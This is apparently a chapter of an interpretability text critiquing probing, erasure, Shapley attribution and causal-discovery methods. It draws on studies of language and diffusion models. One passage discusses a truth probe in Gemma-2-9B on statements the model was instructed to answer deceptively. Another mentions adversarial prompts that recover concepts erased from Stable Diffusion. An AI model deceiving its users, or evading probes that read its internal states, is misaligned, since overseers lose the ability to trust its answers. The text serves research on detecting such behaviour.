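Papers often conflate four findings: that a property can be decoded, that the model uses it, that editing it controls the answer, and that the edit reveals how the model normally works. None of these guarantees the others. The residual stream carries a lot of information that later layers may not use, so a decodable property may have no effect on the answer. A model can also use information that an experimenter can't control, for example because a second copy elsewhere in the model contradicts the edited one. And an edit can change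 the answer through unintended pathways, as Barez and colleagues warn, so it may not reveal how the model normally works.

### Erasing the probe's direction

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests for use by erasing what a probe reads. If the probe's weight vector is w and the activation is h, the experimenter replaces h with

h′ = h − (wᵀh / wᵀw) w

Removing the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's direction w makes the probe give the same output for every input. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so the experimenter trains another probe, erases its direction too, and repeats until new probes perform at chance. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network on the edited activations and measures how its output changes. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the 2021 result as showing that a probe's accuracy need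 not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

Erasure can also damage other information. If the position of a name lies along a unit vector v whose cosine with w is 0.6, erasing w weakens the position signal by a fifth. Repeated rounds remove more directions and do more damage. The edited activations may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training. A drop in performance is therefore evidence that the model uses the erased information only if it is larger than the drop from erasing something else of comparable size.

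A common control is to erase random directions, but these may carry almost no information. Ding found that PixArt-α represents viewing direction in a plane, with one axis for its cosine and one for its sine. Ding erased that plane at block 6 by fixing it at its average value, then trained new probes to read the viewing direction from later blocks.

| Erased at block 6 | Share of variance | Error at next block | Error at last block | Change in noise prediction |
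|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Plane for viewing direction | 31% | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.75 |
| Random plane | 0.2% | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.68 |
| Six other directions with similar variance | 34% | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.28 |

The random plane has less than a hundredth of the variance, so erasing it would do little whatever it contained. The comparison in the last row is much more informative, because erasing those six directions disturbed the network's output almost four times as much as erasing the plane but hardly affected viewing direction. Viewing direction therefore reaches the next block mainly through the plane.

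Ding concludes that direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane. That seems too strong for the last block, where the error is only 13°. The edit covered only patches on the two spheres, so later blocks could have recovered the direction from the rest of the picture. The experiment also measures its outcome by another probe's accuracy, which doesn't show whether the generated image depends on the plane.

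### Which features of a truth probe matter

Tiwari and colleagues used erasure to study a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A different probe from the logistic-regression one, reading layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. An SAE with 16,384 features then split the probe's reading into parts:

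wᵀh ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction.

One ranking ordered the features by their alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|. Another ordered them by the average size of the gradient of the model's answer (the logit of "True" minus that of "False") with respect to fᵢ. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

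They then erased groups of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream and counted how often the answer flipped. The model still gave a valid answer every time.

| Erased | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
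| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Erasing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use that direction, and the paper's title overstates its evidence. However, the features most aligned with the probe are not necessarily the ones that produce the effect. They moved the probe's reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers.

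The ranking here used the gradient alone, so it could favour features that are rarely active. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, so the weak result for gradients is not evidence against that method.

The gap between groups also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. Erasing features that were high in both rankings then flipped 12.2% of answers, while erasing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

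It is also unclear whether these features represent truth or just make the model more likely to answer "True". Among 800 statements, erasing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control, but the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so few answers could change in the other direction. Erasure flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, so the rates are much less lopsided than the counts. It also didn't make the model more honest, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

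### Geometric relations that models do not report

Engineering sketches are a case where probes do well but the model's own answers are poor. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) wrote sketches out as text, listing the type and coordinates of each element but not the constraints between them. They trained linear probes on eight language models to identify the relation between two elements, using eight possible labels, including "parallel", "tangent" and "no constraint".

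They also tested each model directly by having it complete "Constraint(Ei,Ej) =" and taking the label whose first token scored highest. On the same 2,000 pairs, the probes had a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the labels) of 0.68 to 0.73, where chance is 0.125, while the models' outputs scored 0.03 to 0.34. Mistral-7B's output was "coincident" for 99.8% of pairs. Correcting for such biases toward particular labels raised the models' scores to 0.14 to 0.38, still far below the probes.

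The probes' selectivity of 0.56 to 0.60 measures only their margin over chance, because the control used shuffled labels, on which the score comes to about 0.12, or chance level. Two other comparisons are more useful. A non-linear classifier given the raw coordinates scored 0.70, about the same as the probes, and linear probes on networks with random weights scored 0.48 to 0.55. Training therefore seems to make the relations easier to read linearly, without adding information that the text lacked. For a property of the whole sketch, whether it has too few or too many constraints, random networks scored almost as high as trained ones.

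Liang and colleagues tried to control the answers in three of the models by adding the average difference between "parallel" and "no constraint" pairs to the activations. At the largest strength, this produced the answer "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, compared with up to 8% for random directions.

They also ran a patching experiment, in which they added noise to one element and then restored its clean activations at a single layer. Restoring layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. Because the experiment measured the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer, it shows that information travels from the element's tokens to the place where the probe reads it, but not whether the model uses that information.

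The models may have scored lower than the probes because they were given no examples of what the labels meant, whereas each probe learned from thousands. Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their scores from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, slightly above those of probes trained on the same pairs. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the lack of examples. But fine-tuning can also create new representations, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't show that the information was present beforehand. The safest conclusion is that a probe's accuracy doesn't predict how a model will answer without such training.

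### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, found a property in an image diffusion model that was both decodable and controllable. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 15 denoising steps, then labeled the finished pictures using one network that marked the main foreground object and another that estimated the relative depth of every pixel. After discarding unsuitable pictures, they had 246 for training and 371 for testing. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step to predict the finished picture's labels.

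The Dice coefficient measures how well two masks match, and is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. For the foreground, it was 0.84 by step 5, when the partly denoised pictures still looked like noise, and 0.85 at the last step. The best probe on a network with random weights reached only 0.30 at the last step. In one example, the probe could outline the object at step 2, while the labelling network failed when it was given the noisy picture.

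To test whether the activations control the object's position, Chen and colleagues chose a new position for the object, 90 to 120 pixels away both horizontally and vertically. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe predicted the object in that position, then let generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise. They did this five times for each test picture.

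| | Foreground object | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Layers edited | Self-attention in the second half of the U-Net | All self-attention |
| Denoising steps edited | First 5 of 15 | First 3 of 15 |
| Match with the target, edited picture | Dice 0.69 | Error 0.63 |
| Match with the target, original picture | Dice 0.46 | Error 1.02 |

The figures are medians, and for depth, lower error is better. Editing more steps had almost no further effect on the foreground, and edits that began late couldn't effectively move the object. This agrees with the prompt-switching experiments, in which many attributes became fixed early.

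The experiment compares edited pictures with unedited ones, so it doesn't show what other edits of the same size would do. But a random disturbance is unlikely to move an object to a position chosen in advance, so this movement is stronger evidence than a drop in quality after erasure. However, the edit changes many activations at once and may not resemble anything the network does by itself. The result supports the claim that these layers can set a picture's layout, but it doesn't explain how they normally set it.

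Ding tried something similar with viewing direction and failed. Holding the plane at a new direction in blocks 2 to 12 throughout generation changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture, but the camera moved by at most 7° when the target was 90° or 180°. Ding attributes this to the floor, shadows and background, which also determine the viewpoint and which the edit didn't reach. By contrast, Chen and colleagues edited activations across the whole picture. Ding's test also started from noise reconstructed from an existing picture, which may have favoured the original view, and it used only the eight of sixteen pictures that the model could reproduce faithfully.

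### Predicting image quality from attention maps

Probes can also take attention maps as input. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network to predict the quality of the finished picture from the cross-attention maps at an early denoising step. They measured quality with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. They trained the probe on 15,000 prompts and tested it on 5,000 others.

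The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, with 25 denoising steps in total.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| FLUX | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

These correlations are below 0.8, although the paper claims higher values in one place. They are still high enough to be useful. Using the probe to choose the most promising of ten starting noises raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL and from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.

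Cui and colleagues observe that when an object is missing from the finished picture, its early attention map is often scattered. Because they changed nothing in the network, this does not show that scattered attention causes the failure, and at least two other explanations fit. A half-formed picture that is already going wrong could produce both the scattered map and the low score. Or some prompts may be harder than others, and the probe may have learned to recognise them from their maps.

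Choosing among starting noises for the same prompt removes differences between prompts. In FLUX, the improvement from doing this was small, even though the correlation across prompts was high. Part of that correlation may reflect how difficult each prompt is, although the improvement also depends on how much quality varies between noises. The explanation doesn't matter for deciding which pictures to finish, but showing that scattered attention makes an object disappear would require changing the attention weights alone, as in the case of the missing frog.

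## Dividing credit among components with Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to split winnings among players who earn them together. Interpretability researchers treat a network's components as the players and the behaviour under study as the winnings. A component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to every combination of the other components, whereas its removal effect measures only what it adds when all the others are intact.

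### The formula and its axioms

Let N be a set of n components. A coalition S is any subset of them, and the value function v(S) is how much of the behaviour the network shows when only the components in S work normally. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

where R runs over all n! orders in which the components could be added, and P is the set that comes before i in that order. The bracket is i's marginal contribution. Many orders put the same components before i, so an equivalent formula sums over coalitions:

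φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

It is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), so they share out the whole effect.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two outcomes, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two.

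Additivity lets an experimenter compute values for each prompt separately and average them. The Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally, satisfies every Shapley axiom except efficiency.

### What the value function has to specify

The axioms hold for any v, whether or not it has anything to do with the network's mechanism. To define v for the apple sentence, an experimenter has to decide:

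1. Which components are players.
2. What replaces the output of a player outside S: zeros, an average, or its output on the contrast input.
3. Whether the players inside S recompute their outputs from what they now receive, or keep the outputs stored from the original run.
4. What to measure, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

The third decision, whether later components recompute their outputs, is easy to overlook. Suppose every head and MLP is a player and always outputs a stored vector, from either the original run or the contrast run. Then no component can influence another, and the final residual stream is a sum of stored vectors. Ignoring the final normalisation, each component adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is just its direct effect on the logits. Early heads can get credit for their influence on later heads only if the later heads recompute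 their outputs.

*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes SHAP values for attention heads in the language model OLMo-2-1B, but v is the output of a separate logistic regression with one input per head. Leaving out a head removes an input from the regression without changing OLMo-2-1B, so the SHAP values aren't interventional evidence about it.

In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) build v from attention weights and their gradients to avoid running the model on every coalition. They call this a proxy game and acknowledge that the results are only as faithful as the proxy. In their simplest version, v(S) is the sum of one score per token in S. Each token adds the same score to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value equals that score.

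The same is true of attention flow, a method that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow that can pass through the layers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that these flows are Shapley values when all the players are positions in the same layer and v(S) is the total flow through S. They compute the flow once, for the whole network. Blocking one position removes its flow and leaves the others unchanged, so a position adds the same amount to every coalition it joins. The proof fails for players in different layers, because blocking one would change the flow through those downstream.

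This result is less useful than it sounds, because any list of scores is the Shapley values of some game, such as the one where v(S) is the sum of the scores of the players in S. The axioms therefore guarantee properties of flow, not of the model's answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has flow in one layer and none in the next, the model has already extracted all of the token's information about the label. That doesn't follow, since flow is computed without the value vectors and v is defined without the label.

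They also claim to prove that leave-one-out scores, which correspond to removal effects, almost never equal Shapley values. Their own flow game is a counterexample, because removing a position reduces the total flow by exactly that position's Shapley value. The two can differ only when a component's contribution depends on which other components are present, as it usually does in networks.

### Two heads with the same Shapley values

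Suppose two heads, A and B, sit in the same layer, and the rest of the network runs normally. Let v be 1 if the model answers "Mary" and 0 otherwise. In one network either head is enough to produce "Mary", and in another it takes both heads.

| | Either head is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), both heads patched | 0 | 0 |
| v(A), only B patched | 1 | 0 |
| v(B), only A patched | 1 | 0 |
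| v(AB), neither patched | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

When either head is enough, A contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. When both are needed, A contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second. A's average over the two orders is 0.5 in both cases, and by symmetry so is B's.

The last row gives the interaction term:

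v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

This is the effect of patching A while B is intact, minus the effect of patching A when B is also patched. A negative value means the heads can replace each other, and a positive value means they depend on each other. Gong and colleagues' search for backup heads in GPT-2 small uses the same comparison, with the name movers as B.

With more than two components, the interaction between a pair depends on which others are present. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe a family of interaction indices that average it over the coalitions T that contain neither i nor j:

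Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index gives each size of T the same total weight, while the Banzhaf version gives each T the same weight.

These averages can hide interactions too. Suppose the model needs any two of three heads, A, B and C. Without C, heads A and B need each other, and their interaction is +1. With C present, either of them is enough, and it is −1. The index averages to zero, which wrongly suggests that A and B work independently. The three-way term gives the interaction away:

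v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅) = −2

But the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so checking every group quickly becomes expensive.

### Estimating the values

Those 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, far too many to run. The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the heads. For each order, the experimenter starts with every head patched, restores the heads one at a time, and records how much each adds. One order takes 145 runs per prompt pair and gives one marginal contribution for every head. The estimates always satisfy efficiency, because the contributions in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅).

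The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the marginal contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behavior, each contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05. Halving that error takes 400 orders, or 58,000 runs. A head that matters only in rare combinations is harder to measure, since a small sample may include none of them.

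Finding only the most important components can take fewer runs than estimating every component's Shapley value. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which directs further samples to the neurons that could still rank among the top. They report that it found the top neurons orders of magnitude faster than earlier approximations.

A second approach, KernelSHAP, fits a regression. It looks for one number βᵢ per component that minimises

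Σ_S k(S) · [v(∅) + Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ − v(S)]²

subject to the βᵢ adding up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are k(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the sum includes every coalition, the βᵢ are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample of coalitions, they carry sampling error.

The regression can fit badly even when its coefficients are exact. In the two-head example, it predicts v(A) = 0.5, but the true value is 1 in one network and 0 in the other. More samples won't fix this, because an additive model has no term for the interaction between the heads.

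A proxy model can have such terms. Thies and colleagues run the network on a sample of coalitions and train an ensemble of decision trees to predict v(S) from the list of components present. They calculate the Shapley values or interactions of the trees exactly. The result is biased wherever the trees mispredict v, so an optional second step estimates the same quantities for the error, v minus the trees' prediction, and adds them to the result.

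This correction adds noise. For interactions among k of n players, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of sampled coalitions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of samples is far above nᵏ⁻¹. For triples of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, nᵏ⁻¹ is 20,736. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than its main competitors, often by orders of magnitude. However, the players in these tests were mostly input features, so the results may not hold for attention heads.

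Another shortcut is to ignore interactions among three or more components. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses this pairwise approximation to score the 704 heads of the language model TinyLlama on 500 grade-school maths problems. The highest scores were mostly in layers 8 to 16 of 22, which the paper links to compositional reasoning. The scores alone can't establish this link because they don't show what any head does.

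The error from such a shortcut can be large. If any two of three heads are enough to produce the full effect, each head's Shapley value is ⅓. An approximation might instead add a head's solo effect to half of each of its pair interactions, measured with the third head absent. This gives 0 + ½ + ½ = 1, which is three times the correct value.

### Neurons and the parts of an attention head

Few studies have applied Shapley values to components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods into those for input features, training data and components. Its table lists four Shapley methods for training data but only one, Neuron Shapley, for components.

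Ghorbani and Zou developed this method for image classifiers, and used it to find filters (the units of a convolutional network) responsible for biased face recognition and for vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They also found that removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. This shows that the classifier can't work without those filters as a group. It is weaker evidence about what they do, because filters that carry basic visual information for every class would also score highly.

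Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, apply the formula inside a single attention head, with its query, key and value as three players. Each can come from the original prompt or the contrast prompt, which makes only eight coalitions, so no sampling is necessary. The query's share is

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

Here v measures how far the head's output points along an "answer direction", which is the difference between the last-layer activations the model produces when it processes each answer alone. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, queries dominated the Shapley shares for the name mover heads, while keys dominated them for the S-inhibition heads.

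The result for name movers makes sense because the S-inhibition heads influence which tokens the name movers attend to. The result for S-inhibition heads is harder to interpret, because v measures only what a head itself writes along the answer direction, which excludes that influence. Saurez and colleagues change a head's inputs without rerunning the later layers, so the shares measure causal effects on the head's output, not on the model's answer.

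The split between query and key is also somewhat artificial. The attention score depends on their product, q · k. If q′ and k′ are the query and key from the contrast prompt, the interaction term is (q − q′) · (k − k′). The Shapley formula divides this term equally between query and key, although neither produces it alone.

### Component attribution in Stable Diffusion

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, score the individual parameters of Stable Diffusion. Their method, CAD, approximates the effect of setting parameters to zero with a linear model:

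J ≈ b + Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

where J measures how well the network generates a concept, xᵢ is 1 if parameter i is intact and 0 if it is zeroed, and αᵢ is the parameter's score. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduced this kind of model as a way to predict the effect of ablating components. It fits the scores to many random ablations: 100,000 for one image classification, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and 200,000 for one language-model prediction. This would take far too long in a diffusion model, so CAD uses a first-order estimate,

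αᵢ ≈ wᵢ · ∂J/∂wᵢ

where wᵢ is the parameter's value. This is attribution patching applied to weights instead of activations, with zero as the replacement.

CAD's scores are not Shapley values, although its formula resembles KernelSHAP's additive model. CAD uses only the gradient of the intact network and doesn't average over coalitions. For example, let a and b describe two components, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If either component is enough to produce the output, take v = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), and if both are needed, take v = ab. With both present, the gradient gives each component a score of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. These scores equal the effects of removing each component, but the second pair adds up to 2 rather than 1, which violates efficiency. Averaging the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each component its Aumann–Shapley value, which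 is 0.5 in both cases.

To check the approximation, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed small random sets of parameters 1,000 times and found a good correlation between the predicted and actual changes in J. This supports using CAD for random sets, but it is weaker evidence for using CAD on a set made up entirely of the highest-scoring parameters, where interactions may be stronger.

To erase an object, they zeroed the 0.1% of parameters with the highest scores. J was the gap between the network's noise predictions with the object's name and with an empty prompt. A classifier then labeled the new pictures. The table gives its average accuracy, in percent, for ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, erased one at a time.

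| Parameters zeroed in | Erased object | Other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

Zeroing feed-forward parameters was therefore fairly specific to the object. Elsewhere it did much more damage to other objects.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge sits in a small number of parameters, but their own attack tests give reason to doubt this. Adversarial prompts recovered an erased concept in 18% to 69% of attempts, depending on the concept and the attack. Nguyen and colleagues read this as support for localisation, because most rival erasure methods did no better. But if the zeroed parameters had held the concept, no prompt should have recovered it. As with memorised images, the edit may only have blocked the usual way the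 network produces the concept. An attack could also construct a picture from the network's general visual knowledge, so a fair test would include concepts the model never learned.

CAD also finds parameters with negative scores, which Nguyen and colleagues believe suppress a concept. Zeroing them raised the accuracy for "chain saw" from 69.0% to 98.2% and for "cassette player" from 7.2% to 27.6%. In this experiment, J was the negative of the training loss on five real photographs of the object. Zeroing parameters that raise that loss is a crude form of training on those photographs, so better pictures don't show that the parameters normally suppress the concept. Nguyen and colleagues also chose photographs that their classifier labelled correctly, then used the same classifier to judge the results.

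Another experiment multiplied the negative parameters instead of zeroing them. A factor of 1.5 had almost no effect on the target objects, but a factor of 2 cut their average accuracy to 3.5%. A linear model would predict half as much change in J at 1.5 as at 2. The classifier may explain part of this sudden drop, since accuracy can stay high until a picture crosses some threshold, but the drop is still a reason not to extrapolate CAD's scores to large changes.

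### Credit for training data and prompt words

*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also uses Shapley values, but divides credit among the people who supplied the training data rather than among model components. Here v(S) is a property of a model trained only on the data from the contributors in S, such as the demographic diversity of the faces it generates. Retraining a full model for each coalition would take too long, so they prune the original model, fine-tune it briefly on each subset and apply KernelSHAP.

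Efficiency is useful here because a company dividing a fixed payment among contributors needs the shares to add up to the total. But we can't tell from a contributor's share where in the network their pictures had an effect.

The players can also be the words of a prompt. The master's thesis *Attribution Methods for Explainability of Predictive and Deep Generative Diffusion Models* (Yadeta, 2025) uses Aumann–Shapley values to credit words in Stable Diffusion 1.5. A high score for "red" would indicate that the picture depends on that word, but finding which layers turn the door red would require altering the layers themselves.

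### Objections and replies

Most coalitions put the network in a state it never enters in normal use. In a random order of 144 heads, a typical coalition takes dozens of heads from one run and dozens from the other, and later layers may respond to the mixture in unusual ways. Part of a Shapley value may therefore describe how the network behaves on these mixtures rather than in normal use. Ordinary patching also creates mixed states, but a removal effect changes only one component at a time. Using a contrast input close to the original makes the mixtures less unusual, as does limiting the players to a few heads and leaving everything else intact.

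The choice of players also affects the result. If any one of three heads is enough, each gets ⅓. If the experimenter treats two of them as a single component, the third head's share rises to ½, although nothing in the network has changed. Lin and colleagues treat each contributor as a single player for a related reason. Adding up the values of individual pictures can misstate the value of a contributor's whole collection. Components often have no such natural grouping, so researchers should choose one before they see the scores.

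Another complaint is that the average may not match any effect that occurs in the network. In the two-head example, no patch to A ever changes the outcome by 0.5. Defenders can reply that the Shapley value is meant to divide credit fairly, and that it correctly gives two interchangeable heads equal, non-zero credit. That is a good reason to use it for dividing payments, but it is less clear why an explanation of a mechanism should divide credit into shares that add up to the total. If two heads are both necessary, each could reasonably count as fully responsible.

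Removal effects can't be recovered from Shapley values alone. Two components can each have a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the effect of removing either one is 0 or 1. In general, n values can't determine the payoffs of 2ⁿ coalitions. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result for input features in 2024. For reasonably flexible models, scores that satisfy efficiency and additivity can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to a change in a feature.

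Given these results, Shapley values may still be useful as a summary, but they can't replace the intervention of interest. For a small group of heads, the experimenter can avoid the problem by reporting v for every coalition. Ten heads form only 1,024 coalitions, so it is feasible to run them all, and every removal effect and interaction within the group can be calculated from the payoffs.

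## Finding the graph of influences with causal discovery

Causal discovery tries to recover a graph whose arrows show which components influence which others. Patching scores and Shapley values rank components, but a ranking doesn't show whether two high-scoring heads form a chain or work in parallel.

A network's architecture already determines every possible direct causal connection between its components. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, count roughly 10⁴ of these connections in GPT-2 small and 10⁶ in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still have to find which few of them matter for a given behaviour, and how SAE features, which aren't part of the architecture, depend on one another.

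### Inferring a graph from data

Constraint-based discovery relies on tests of independence. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Erase the line between two variables if they are independent, either outright or once some of the other variables are held fixed. Try small sets of other variables first.
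3. Find each trio X – Y – Z with no line between X and Z. If X and Z were independent without holding Y fixed, point both arrows into Y.
4. Orient as many of the remaining lines as possible without creating a cycle or another such trio.

For linear relations and normally distributed variables, the usual test is whether the partial correlation is zero:

ρ(X, Z given Y) = (ρ_XZ − ρ_XY ρ_YZ) / √((1 − ρ_XY²)(1 − ρ_YZ²))

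The algorithm often can't orient every line, because different graphs can imply the same independences, as do the chain X → Y → Z, the reverse chain and the fork X ← Y → Z. In a network, the order of computation determines most directions, so the algorithm mainly has to decide which lines to keep.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, state the two assumptions that such methods generally need. Under the causal Markov assumption, a variable is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed. Under the faithfulness assumption, every independence in the data follows from the graph and none is a coincidence. (This has nothing to do with the faithfulness of a circuit, which is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces.)

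Score-based discovery scores each possible graph, typically by its fit to the data minus a penalty for the number of arrows, and searches for the best one. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without cycles, so the search usually changes one arrow at a time. NOTEARS, a method from 2018, instead adjusts a whole matrix of arrow weights by continuous optimisation.

### Three variables that break the assumptions

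Let X, Y and Z be numbers that summarise the outputs of three heads, in order of computation. Suppose that Y = X + u and Z = Y + v, where X, u and v are independent and each has variance 1. The correlation is 0.71 between X and Y, 0.82 between Y and Z, and 0.58 between X and Z. Since 0.71 × 0.82 = 0.58, the partial correlation between X and Z given Y is zero, and the PC algorithm correctly erases the line from X to Z.

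This works because u and v give Y and Z some variation of their own. Activations in a language model have no such independent noise, since the prompt determines all of them. Small changes to the example produce three different errors:

| Problem | True mechanism | Lines the tests keep |
|---|---|---|
| Y has no variation of its own | Y = X, Z = Y + v | X – Y only |
| Nobody recorded X | Y = X + u, Z = X + v | Y – Z, although neither influences the other |
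| Two routes cancel | Y = u − X, Z = X + Y + v | X – Y and Y – Z, but not X – Z |

In the first row, Y adds no information about Z once X is known, and X adds none once Y is known, so the algorithm erases both lines to Z. (The partial-correlation formula gives 0/0.) This happens whenever an experimenter records everything that determines Y. Recording more variables makes this problem worse but eases the second one.

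The third row resembles self-repair. X influences Z directly, but Y offsets the effect, so X and Z are uncorrelated. An experimenter who changes X while holding Y at its usual value would find the missing arrow from X to Z.

These are extreme cases. Real activations are more often near-copies than exact ones, which makes the tests unstable rather than undefined.

### A graph over words, from attention

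Rohekar and colleagues apply constraint-based discovery to the tokens of a single input. They start with the last layer's attention matrix A, whose row i holds the attention weights from position i to every position. If the value vectors at different positions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance between the layer's outputs is proportional to AAᵀ. Rescaling this matrix gives a correlation for each pair of tokens, and partial-correlation tests then produce a graph that can also mark possible unobserved common causes. Causal discovery ordinarily needs many observations of one system, but this method produces a separate graph for each input from one forward pass.

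For example, suppose two words each give an attention weight of 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to themselves, and the first token attends only to itself. The two words have a correlation of 0.64/0.68, or 0.94. Their partial correlation given the first token is zero, so the graph connects each word to the first token but not to the other word. An attention sink produces this pattern, and the first token would be the hub of the graph even if its value vector were close to zero.

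The assumption that value vectors at different positions are uncorrelated is hard to defend. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about the distribution of sums and doesn't imply this. The two occurrences of "John", for example, probably have similar value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues also show that a linear causal model exists with the same covariance as the attention layer's output. But such a model exists for any covariance matrix, so this isn't evidence that attention estimates one.

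Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the method allows, provided that a structural causal model generated each training sequence and that each token's output vector represents it uniquely. The "true graph" describes the process that produced the sequence, not the network. Such a graph makes sense for a recommender system, one of their two applications, because watching one film may lead someone to watch another. It is less clear what it would mean for "store" to cause "apple". They allow for such cases, in which one can still read the graph as a list of independences. The method changes nothing inside the network, so it provides only associational evidence about the network.

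### Searching the wiring by intervention

ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts with the existing connections between the network's components. A component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so an experimenter can patch a single connection by replacing one term of that sum with its value from the contrast input. Every other component still receives the original output. ACDC works backwards from the model's output, patches each connection in turn, and permanently removes it if the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold.

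*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares ACDC to the PC algorithm, which also starts with every connection and removes some. But PC keeps a connection if the two variables remain dependent, whereas ACDC keeps one if cutting it changes the model's output on the task. ACDC therefore finds a circuit for one behaviour, and can leave out connections that carry plenty of information.

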